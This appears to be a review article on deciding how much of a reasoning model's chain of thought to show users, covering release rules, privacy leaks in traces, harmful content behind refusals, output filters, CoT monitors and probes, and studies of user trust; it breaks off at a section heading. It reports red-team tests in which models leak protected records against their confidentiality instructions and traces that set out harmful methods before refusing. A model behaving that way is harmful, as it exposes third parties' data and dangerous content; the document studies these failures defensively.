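# Deciding when to show users a model's reasoning: risk estimates, statistical guarantees and transparency

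## What it means to release a model's reasoning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. This intermediate text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few lines to many pages and may include calculations, abandoned attempts and passages copied from documents in the model's input.

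The operator of a reasoning model has to decide how much of the trace users see. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show them a summary (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). An operator could also decide separately for each trace, by estimating how likely it is to contain something wrong, private or dangerous and showing it only if the estimate is low enough. Whether that works depends on how good the estimate is and what failure rate a given cut-off produces. It also depends on what "showing the reasoning" means, because the phrase covers several acts and other decisions inside the same system use very similar scores.

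### How a trace comes about

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) represents a complete reply as an opening marker, reasoning steps r₁ to r_T, a closing marker, and the answer a. The model generates the markers itself, so software can split the reply at the closing marker and treat the reasoning and the answer differently. The model writes the answer last, with all of the reasoning in its context, so the reasoning can help it the way scratch paper helps a person.

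A model's trace may not be a sound derivation of its answer, even when the answer is right. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that prominent published training recipes, such as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, base the reward mainly on whether the final answer is right. This favours traces that lead to right answers, whether or not the individual steps are valid. To test how reliably a right answer indicates valid steps, they trained small models (124 million parameters) on synthetic school-maths problems in which a program can check every quantity and dependency. On problems no longer than those in the training data, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than those in the training data, 31.6% of the right answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of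 those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

In a harsher test, the models trained on traces from entirely different problems. They still answered about 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, but never produced a valid trace. These are tiny models on an artificial task, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial systems. Still, whether a trace is sound and whether an answer is correct are separate questions, and checking one is a poor substitute for checking the other.

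### An example

Take an invented case. A physiotherapy clinic runs a billing assistant, and its software puts the records of every patient with the customer's surname into the model's input. Lena Hart writes that she had three sessions at £40 each, that members get 10% off, and that she has a £12 credit from last month. What does she owe? The model produces this trace:

1. Three sessions at £40 come to £120.
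2. There are two Harts on file. Tom Hart, born 4 May 1961, has a slipped disc and is not a member. Lena Hart is a member, so the discount applies.
3. Ten per cent of £120 is £12, which leaves £108.
4. She has a £12 credit, so the bill is £108 + £12 = £120.
5. She owes £120.

The answer that follows is "You owe £120." The first three steps are sound, but step 4 adds the credit instead of subtracting it, so the total should be £96. Step 2 also contains another patient's date of birth and diagnosis, which Lena did not ask for and has no right to see.

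The leak is plausible. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave open-weight models synthetic records of several people and instructed the models never to pass on anyone else's data. One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

### The release rule and its five outputs

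A release rule is a function of three things: the question q, the trace τ and the reader u. It returns one of five outputs:

R(q, τ, u) ∈ {full trace, part, redacted version, summary, nothing}

The answer itself goes out in all five cases, because holding back an answer is a different decision. For Lena Hart the outputs look like this:

| Output | What she reads besides the answer | Tom Hart's data | Can she find the mistake? |
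|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Steps 1 to 5 as written | Exposed | Yes, in step 4 |
| Part | Steps 1 to 3 | Exposed | Only if she wonders how £108 became £120 |
| Redacted version | Steps 1 to 5, without Tom Hart's details | Hidden | Yes, in step 4 |
| Summary | "Added up the sessions, applied the discount and accounted for the credit" | Hidden | No, and the wording suggests that the credit came off |
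| Nothing | No reasoning | Hidden | Only by doing the sum herself |

The rule in the second row is supposed to be the careful one because it shows only part of a trace, but it chooses that part by the risk of error. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called CROP, which scores every step for the risk of error and keeps the longest opening run of steps whose scores stay at or below a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a word problem about trading cards, the threshold is 0.156. The first two steps score 0.004 and 0.000. The third, which leaves out the subtraction of eight lost cards, scores 0.473, so CROP keeps two steps. The last four steps all score below 0.05 even though they carry the mistake through to a wrong answer, which is a good reason to keep an unbroken opening rather than every low-scoring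 step. Cheung and colleagues designed the method for review and repair, where a person or a model redoes the discarded remainder, not for deciding what to show users. Even with a perfect error score, CROP would cut Lena's trace after step 3, and the part it kept would include Tom Hart's diagnosis.

Redaction can also leave private information in the text. If the software removes the birth date and the diagnosis but leaves "is not a member", Lena still learns something about Tom. Otroshi Shahreza found a more extreme case of the same weakness, in which models answered yes-or-no questions about another person's record. A filter that searches for identifiers would find none in a one-word reply. A summary is a new text, so a rule that has scored the trace has not yet scored what the user will read. In the study by Palod and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini summarized DeepSeek R1's traces.

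The best output depends on u. For Lena it is probably the redacted version, but an employee of the clinic who has to find out how the leak happened needs the full trace. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting readers into tiers. Academic researchers would get raw traces with personal information anonymised, businesses would get restricted access under licence, and the general public would get a simplified step-by-step account with a warning that it may be wrong. Under that proposal, access depends mainly on the reader's category. A risk-based rule also takes the content of τ into account, so the same reader may get one trace in full and see nothing of another.

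### Decisions that resemble release

Confidence scores and thresholds also determine whether a model reasons, how long it reasons, whether it answers, and when an internal monitor raises an alarm. A system can make all these decisions correctly and still show a user something it should have withheld.

In confidence-gated chain of thought, the model first answers directly, then runs again with reasoning only if its confidence in that answer falls below a threshold. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* that this could cut the use of reasoning by 25–30% while preserving accuracy, although no single measure of confidence worked best across models and tasks. If the model is unsure of its answer about Lena's bill, the gate is right to call for a trace even though the release rule is also right to withhold it.

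Conformal Thinking is about how long a model should reason. Its method tracks a confidence signal as the trace grows and stops the reasoning when the signal passes an upper threshold, where the answer is probably right, or falls below a lower one, where the problem is probably too hard for the model. The lower threshold rises as reasoning goes on. A trace may be suitable to show even when the model should stop reasoning. For example, a hard competition problem may trip the lower threshold, which suggests that more tokens would be wasted, but the unfinished attempt may be harmless and useful to a student, who could see it in full.

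Abstention means declining to give a direct answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also count replies that express uncertainty or point out what is missing from the question, along with "I don't know". If step 4 in Lena's trace is corrected, the answer becomes £96, which is right, and the model has no reason to abstain. But step 2 still contains Tom Hart's diagnosis, so the operator should send the answer and withhold the trace as it stands.

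Conversely, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question even when the trace expressed doubt. A user could find that doubt only in the trace. The two reasoning models they compared with non-reasoning counterparts abstained correctly 24% less often on average, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness across several model families. Some abstention methods do not produce a single trace that could be released. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) choose an answer by a weighted vote over many sampled traces. On a set of school-maths problems, they abstain on fewer than 5% and reach 90.1% accuracy on the answers they accept. This accuracy does not show whether any of the traces behind those answers is fit to read.

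An internal monitor is a program or person that checks the model's reasoning for misbehaviour, whether or not any user sees it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists conditions for such monitoring, including that the trace be in readable human language and be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. A trace can meet both conditions without ever reaching a user. In Lena's case, the reason to hide step 2 from her is also the reason the monitor should read it. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. In 3–12% of their samples, depending on model and dataset, the trace looked safe but the final response was harmful. They therefore train probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text. When such a probe raises a justified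 alarm, the operator should block the answer, even though the trace alone might be harmless to show.

### Why one threshold cannot cover every fault

A release rule may have to guard against wrong steps, private data, harmful content and false trust, where a user accepts a wrong answer because of the explanation shown with it. Private data and harmful content can appear in the trace even when the answer is clean. Across four model families, Otroshi Shahreza found protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3–49% of complete replies. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of harmful requests and found unsafe reasoning with a safe answer in 25.2% and 15.0% of replies. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 may set out harmful material at length in its trace before refusing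 in its answer.

The simplest risk-based rule computes one risk score and withholds the text when the score exceeds a threshold λ. This rule can fail on Lena's trace, where step 2 reveals a diagnosis and step 4 contains a mistake. Suppose the error scores are 0.05 for step 2 and 0.80 for step 4, and the privacy scores are 0.95 and 0.05. With λ at 0.5, using only the error score would release the diagnosis, and using only the privacy score would release the mistake. Averaging the two scores gives 0.50 for step 2 and 0.425 for step 4. A harmless step that scores 0.45 on both also averages 0.45, which is higher than step 4, so any λ that releases the harmless step also releases the mistake.

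Taking the larger of the two scores would fix this example, but it would tie the tolerances for the two faults together. The clinic might accept an arithmetic slip in one trace out of ten, but another patient's diagnosis in no more than one out of a thousand. A shared threshold λ cannot set these limits separately, because the same value can correspond to different probabilities on the two scores. This can happen even with a single fault. In the worked examples of Cheung and colleagues, the calibrated threshold for errors is 0.995 on a set of arithmetic problems and 0.156 on a set of word problems. An operator could rescale the scores until one threshold suited them all, but that would be equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each score.

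The faults also call for different remedies. It makes sense to cut a trace before a wrong step and to redact a birth date, but a trace that gives instructions for a phishing attack may have nothing worth showing. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for this kind of problem, tested on model replies rather than reasoning traces. Each risk gets its own score, threshold, budget and response, and the operator ranks the risks by priority. The scheme applies only the response for the highest-priority risk whose score exceeds its threshold. With privacy ranked first, it would redact step 2 of Lena's trace but still show the wrong sum in step 4. A version for traces would have to check the redacted text again for the remaining faults.

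False trust fits least well, because it depends on the reader and on whether the answer is wrong, and a score for a single step captures neither. Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers to exam problems that were mostly too hard for them, half of which the model had got wrong. Those who saw the full trace judged 64.5% of the answers correct, against 57.3% among those who saw only the answer, but a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong (41.9% against 47.3%). With 25 people in each group, that second difference is too small to rely on. A rule that withholds more text as the risk score rises assumes that less text means less harm, and nobody has yet established that for false trust.

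## Private and harmful material in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can contain private or harmful material that does not appear in the answer, because reasoning models copy parts of their input into the trace and explore options they later reject.

### Why the trace holds more than the answer

Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, give an example of copying. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to announce an employee's promotion without revealing his name, staff number or email address. The announcement used placeholders, but in the trace the model had written out all three items in a list of what to leave out. One placeholder it considered for the email address was a version of the address in square brackets. An instruction to keep something out of the answer can bring it into the trace, because the model works out in writing how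 to comply.

Options the model rejects can end up in the trace in a similar way. A model asked for something dangerous may sketch how to do it before deciding to refuse. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that training mainly rewards accurate and safe answers, which leaves the content of the trace largely unchecked. Traces can also be much longer than answers, which leaves more room for such material. In the paper's comparison of unsafe texts, some traces ran past 3,000 tokens, while answers from two standard test sets mostly stayed under 500.

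### How often private data leaks

According to Das and colleagues, *Leaky Thoughts* (Green and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models leaked sensitive details more often in the trace than in the answer, and that longer reasoning made this worse.

Otroshi Shahreza measured the two kinds of leak separately. He put three synthetic records and a confidentiality rule in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). He then sent 630 requests, seven in each of 90 scenarios. In each scenario, one request asked directly for another person's social security number and diagnosis, three gave a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, and three asked the model to translate, summarise or export records. A reply counted as a leak if it contained any protected detail other than a name. The table gives the results with reasoning switched on, as percentages of the replies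 in which the model finished reasoning within its token limit.

| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Leak in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 | 87 |
| Apertus 70B | 51 | 20 | 73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 | 89 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 | 50 |

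The "only in the trace" column shows how much withholding every trace would reduce leaks. For Olmo 3.1 32B Think, it would cut leaks from 50% of replies to almost none. For Apertus 8B, it would cut them only from 87% to 79%, because the answers leak too. A model's traces can therefore leak even if its figure in this column is low.

Testing only the answers can miss leaks in the reasoning trace. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B leaked private information in 55% of its answers. With reasoning, this fell to 42%, but the share of replies with a leak in either the trace or the answer rose to 65%. The gap between answers and full replies was wider when the user asked a yes-or-no question about someone's record. In the seven models tested this way, 36–87% of replies included the record in the trace but gave a one-word answer.

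Control runs suggest that the automatic check worked. It found nothing when the prompt contained no records, and it found the user's own record in 85–100% of replies when the user asked for it. But most of the requests were attempts to extract data, and no safeguard outside the model blocked them, so the measured leak rates do not estimate how often leaks occur in ordinary use. Even so, 3% is 30 times the limit of one in a thousand that Lena Hart's clinic might set, and 630 requests are too few to confirm a rate that low.

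Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, tested whether asking models to reason step by step makes them reveal more personal data. They put a synthetic item of personal data into the prompt and then asked for it, using six models and eleven types of data, with 100 trials for each combination. On average, the item appeared in 52.3% of replies to plain questions and in 86.3% of replies when the prompt also asked the model to reason step by step and list its steps. Llama 3.3's leak rate for email addresses rose from 1% to 100%. OpenAI's o3 leaked least in both conditions, at 16.8% and 63.7%. Because these figures combine leaks in the steps with leaks in the answer, and the step-by-step prompt asked for the item as the final answer, they are better evidence that such prompts weaken refusals than of what a hidden trace contains.

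Shorter reasoning did not reduce leakage much. In most of the models, leakage jumped at the smallest reasoning allowance tested, 138 tokens, and then levelled off. The exception was o3, whose leakage rose from nearly zero to 53% as the allowance grew to 1,035 tokens, apparently because the smaller allowances often cut its replies short.

### Filters that catch leaks

Ahrend and colleagues also compared five filters that check a model's output for personal data. One looks for simple patterns, such as the @ in an email address. Another is a small text classifier trained on 2,220 examples. The third, GLiNER2, is a 205-million-parameter model that picks out names, card numbers and similar items. The other two are general language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus, used as judges.

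For a filter, recall is the share of actual leaks that it catches. (The paper's formula instead gives the share of sensitive tokens that leak, but its results treat higher recall as better, which only makes sense for the share caught.) A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so it also matters how many of its alarms are correct, which is its precision. The F1 score combines the two:

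F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Risk-weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the different types of data, giving more weight to the types that do more damage:

risk-weighted F1 = Σ wₖ F1ₖ / Σ wₖ

Here k runs over the eleven types. Names, sex, job titles and company names have weight 1. Birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of network address have weight 3, and credit card and social security numbers have weight 9. The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 37. A filter that scored 1 on credit card and social security numbers and 0 on the other nine types would get a weighted score of 18/37, or about 0.49, compared with an unweighted average of 0.18.

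| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.414 | 0.632 |
| Small classifier | 0.321 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.492 | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.848 | 0.741 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks, while GLiNER2 did better on the types of data given the most weight. The uncertainty intervals for their risk-weighted scores overlap substantially (0.740–0.937 for GLiNER2, 0.551–0.924 for Opus), so their ranking on that measure could be due to chance. Scores differed more between the models being tested. As a judge, Opus scored above 0.99 on the outputs of Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.256 on those of DeepSeek-R1, where the pattern matcher did best, with 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 rewords the data in its long reasoning in ways that filters miss. If so, a filter that does well on short, tidy outputs may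 fail on the long traces that a release rule has to cover.

None of the eleven data types covers a diagnosis, so a filter built for them could catch Tom Hart's name and birth date in Lena's trace but miss his slipped disc. It could also mistake the sum in step 4 for a phone number, because the pattern for phone numbers is a plus sign. A clinic would need its own list of data types and weights, and would have to test the filter on traces from the model it uses.

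### Changing what the model writes

The simplest safeguard, telling the model not to write personal data in its trace, did not significantly reduce leaks confined to the trace in any of seven models. Otroshi Shahreza added the sentence "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either" to the confidentiality rule and reran the requests. The only significant change was a rise in these leaks from 13% to 17% in Olmo 3 7B Think.

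Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treat privacy leaks as a failure to follow instructions within the trace. They trained models on examples in which the reasoning follows instructions, using separate sets of add-on weights for the trace and the answer. Results on privacy benchmarks improved by up to 51.9 percentage points, though performance on the task itself sometimes fell.

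Das and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models on reasoning traces that avoid or disguise sensitive details. They used GPT-4o to write 350 training examples, mostly medical and financial, each with a question, a trace and an answer. They compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, which they gave a long system prompt telling them to replace personal data with placeholders before reasoning. The main measure was the share of tokens in the trace that repeated personal data. Fine-tuning reduced this share from 5.0% to 0.06% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 3.0% to 0.8% in Llama 3.3 70B. The system prompt reduced it to 1.3% in Llama but raised it to 5.8% in GPT-OSS-20B.

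A second measure gave partly different results. GPT-4o-mini scored the privacy of each trace out of 100, and GPT-OSS-20B's traces scored higher with the system prompt (98.6) than with fine-tuning (96.9). Das and colleagues acknowledge that their token count may miss some personal data and include text that is not personal. Neither measure shows how many traces contain any leak at all, which is the number an operator most needs. If a diagnosis takes up five tokens of a 1,000-token trace, the leakage rate is 0.5%, but anyone who reads the trace learns the diagnosis.

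Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, leave the model's weights alone and adjust its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged them separately for prompts that led to leaking traces (μ_leak) and for those that did not (μ_safe). The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v:

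v = (μ_leak − μ_safe) / ‖μ_leak − μ_safe‖

For a new prompt with activations h at the model's final layer, SALT replaces them with

h′ = h + c·v

before the model starts to write. Since v points towards leaking, a negative c moves the activations the other way. A larger adjustment should suppress more leaks but may also disturb the answer, so Batra and colleagues chose its size on a separate set of examples.

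They tested the method on 2,912 cases from a benchmark reconstructed by Green and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each trace leaked. The share of leaking traces fell from 72.7% to 59.5% for QwQ-32B, from 38.5% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.7% to 5.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The paper reports these as reductions of 18–31%, but those are relative figures, and QwQ-32B still leaked in about six traces out of ten. The DeepSeek model's low rate is not very reassuring, because its answers scored only 0.106 for usefulness, against 0.812 for QwQ-32B. Llama's usefulness score dropped by 6.3%, although the paper claims a loss of less than 5%.

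An operator that trains or steers its model would therefore still need a filter, but the filter would have fewer leaks to catch. Suppose that 10% of traces leak and the filter misses 15% of those. Then 1.5% of all traces reach users with private data in them. If training cuts the leaks to 2% of traces, and the remaining leaks are no harder to spot, the figure drops to 0.3%, which is still three times the clinic's limit.

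### Harmful content behind a refusal

A moderation tool that judges a reply by its conclusion will pass a trace that explains how to do something dangerous and then declines to help. Li and colleagues built ReasoningShield, a pair of small classifiers with one and three billion parameters, to catch such traces. The classifiers read the question and the trace without the answer, and assign one of three levels:

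- **0, safe:** the trace contains nothing that a reader could misuse.
- **0.5, potentially harmful:** it gives partial or general information about a harmful method, without enough detail to carry it out.
- **1, harmful:** it contains instructions that someone could act on.

A trace that sets out a workable method is still at level 1 if the model then refuses to help. A respectable framing does not lower the level either. One test question cites privacy organisations and asks, in the name of education, how someone could find a company director's home address and family details from public records. The model's trace starts with a reminder to be careful and ends with a refusal, but explores sources of private information in between. Two established moderation tools, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, rated the trace safe, while ReasoningShield flagged the middle passage. Reasoning that is misleading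 but gives no help with harm would count as safe on this scale.

Three researchers labelled the 2,200 test traces by hand. Four open-weight and four commercial models produced the traces, and the training data came only from the open-weight models. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, with levels 0.5 and 1 counted as unsafe.

| Classifier | Traces from open-weight models | Traces from commercial models |
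|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o with LlamaGuard-3's instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's instructions | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 91.8 | 81.4 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the classifier what to look for. GPT-4o gained about 12 points on open-weight traces and 15 on commercial ones when it received ReasoningShield's instructions. With the same instructions, Qwen2.5-72B slightly outperformed ReasoningShield on commercial traces. ReasoningShield's clearest advantage is its lower memory use: it needs about 6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 135 GB for Qwen.

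With an F1 score of 81.4, the classifier could be missing many harmful traces and raising few false alarms, or the reverse. An operator deciding which traces to release would want to know the two rates separately, because missed traces expose users to dangerous text, while false alarms only deprive them of harmless reasoning.

### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction, unlike withholding, leaves the surrounding reasoning in place, and that reasoning may still depend on the removed text. Suppose Lena asks how much older Tom Hart is than she is, and the trace notes that he was born in 1961 and she was born in 1990, a difference of 29 years. If the software removes only "1961", Lena can recover it by subtracting 29 from 1990.

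Otroshi Shahreza tested this kind of inference on answers. Each question required computing something from a record, such as an age difference or whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis. To rule out lucky guesses, he asked the model each question twice, changing one field of the records in between so that the correct answer changed too. Qwen3 8B got both versions right in 19% of pairs without reasoning and in 75% with it. For Apertus 8B the figures were 26% and 91%. The experiment did not include redacted traces, but they may keep both the computed value and the steps that led to it, so they could well reveal more than the answers do.

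Thorough redaction would therefore have to remove every step that depends on the private data, which is sometimes most of the trace. Harmful instructions are similarly hard to redact, because a knowledgeable reader may be able to fill in one missing step. Li and colleagues tested how well classifiers detect harmful traces, but did not test whether the traces are safe after redaction.

A trace withheld from the user may remain in the model's context for the rest of the conversation, where it can leak into later answers. Otroshi Shahreza took conversations in which the first trace had leaked a record but the answer had not, removed the other people's records from the system prompt, kept the earlier trace, and had the user ask what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. An operator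 can avoid this by deleting withheld traces from the conversation history.

Refusing to answer can also reveal private information. When asked whether a patient had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. If 10% of patients have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a given patient has one from 10% to 25%.

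A release rule could leak in the same way. If it withholds only the traces that mention a psychiatric diagnosis, a user who asks the same question about several people can learn something from which traces are missing. The operator could prevent this by basing the decision only on the question and the reader, but then the rule would also have to withhold traces that contain nothing private.

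## What shown reasoning does to a user's judgement

A trace that contains nothing private or harmful can still lead a user to accept a wrong answer. An operator might therefore withhold any reasoning it considers doubtful. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Reasoning makes people more willing to accept an answer, even when the answer is wrong.
2. Readers cannot tell doubtful reasoning from sound reasoning.
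3. Doubtful reasoning comes with wrong answers more often than other reasoning does.

If all three premises are true, withholding doubtful reasoning should stop users from accepting some wrong answers. Experiments only partly support each premise. Users who see no reasoning may also reject correct answers, a drawback the argument omits.

### Whether reasoning makes people accept wrong answers

Testing this requires comparing people who see the reasoning with people who see only the answer, and counting right and wrong answers separately. Palod and colleagues made this comparison in their exam study. High-school graduates each judged answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw DeepSeek R1's full traces, summaries of those traces, arguments for the answers, or arguments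 both for and against them. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without links to sources. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

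In the table, accepting an answer means judging it correct (exam problems) or giving the same answer as the AI (factual questions).

| Task | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems | Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Exam problems | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Exam problems | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
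| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Factual questions | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Factual questions | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Factual questions | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

On the exam problems, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. According to the paper, only the two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summaries also had this effect, to a smaller degree. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers.

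Each of these percentages comes from only about 100 judgements, and the paper's main text gives no significance tests. Even if the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the change for wrong answers would be about 14 points in either direction. A full trace could therefore make people noticeably more or less likely to accept wrong answers.

On the factual questions, the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The second increase is less certain, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. But the explanation also had effects that would make a mistake harder to discover. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

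Sources worked better than explanations. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0 points. When participants also got an explanation, acceptance of wrong answers rose back to 76.9%, close to the 78.2% for answers with neither.

Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend. The explanations are therefore more like the one-sided argument in the exam study than a reasoning trace, which may include doubts and abandoned attempts. So there is some evidence that text written to defend an answer persuades people of wrong answers, but very little that a raw trace does. If raw traces are less likely to mislead people, an operator that replaces a trace containing doubts with a polished justification could increase users' trust in wrong answers.

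### Which mistakes readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning about moral situations. Each situation consisted of a picture and a short text, and the reasoning ended with a verdict that it was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers chose moral questions partly because readers cannot easily verify such verdicts. They started with sound reasoning and edited some of it to drop a necessary step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

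| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers can therefore often tell that something is wrong, at least when someone asks them to look. How often they succeed seems to depend on what they need to know to spot the flaw. They can find a contradiction by reading the text carefully, and an invented detail by comparing the text with the picture, but they have to work out what should have been there to notice a missing step. Unfortunately, Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models that handle both images and text.

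The paper interprets its results more pessimistically. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (r = 0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (r = −0.45), which Park and colleagues take as a sign that trust depends mainly on agreement with the verdict. But the negative correlation would also appear if readers trusted the system less after finding an error, as they should. Trust was indeed lowest for the two kinds of flaw that readers noticed most often.

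The wording also varied, with some versions using hedges such as "might" and others using confident phrases such as "without doubt". Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. For example, it would reduce a 66% chance of reporting an error to about 54%. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Readers may therefore find fewer mistakes if a summary of a trace leaves out the model's hedges.

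A flaw in an explanation does not always stop people from accepting the answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Some of the difference may come from the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

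*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found high acceptance of flawed reasoning. The 68 participants checked factual claims with an AI that gave an answer and a step-by-step rationale. They accepted the answer 94% of the time when the rationale was correct and 86% of the time when it was flawed. A sentence about the AI's confidence made a slightly larger difference. Acceptance was 96% when the rationale ended with a statement of certainty, 91% with no such statement and 84% with a statement of doubt. Every participant saw each kind of ending with both correct and flawed rationales, so the statements gave no real information about the rationale's quality.

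Some participants saw the rationale at once, others saw it after a short delay, and the rest could press a button to see it. The timing made no significant difference. Everyone had access to a rationale, so the experiment did not test whether people would have judged the answers better without one.

### Doubtful reasoning that leads to right answers

In one example from Sun and colleagues, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. Its rationale wrongly places Miami in California, then correctly places it on the Atlantic. A reader who spots the California error and rejects the answer because of it makes the wrong decision.

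Models can often give a right answer with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces from unrelated problems, and these models got most problems of familiar length right without ever producing a valid trace. A release rule that used a perfect detector of invalid steps would have withheld every trace, including those that came with right answers. A release rule's effect on false trust depends on how well its risk score predicts wrong answers, which is different from how well it finds faulty steps.

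Readers' own impressions of a trace predict this only weakly. After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages make it possible to work out what happened among those who saw full traces:

| Reader's view of the trace | Answers that were wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
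|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 45% | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 56% | 53% | 22% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer, while those who found it unhelpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. But if the pattern is real, traces that read well are the most dangerous. Filtering traces with a risk score that mainly detects visible confusion would then withhold the ones that already make readers suspicious and show the persuasive ones.

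The ratings are also a reason not to choose explanations by how much users like them. People found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and the full traces only 56.5%, even though a different model wrote the arguments afterwards and the arguments could not show how R1 reached its answer.

### What readers need in order to check

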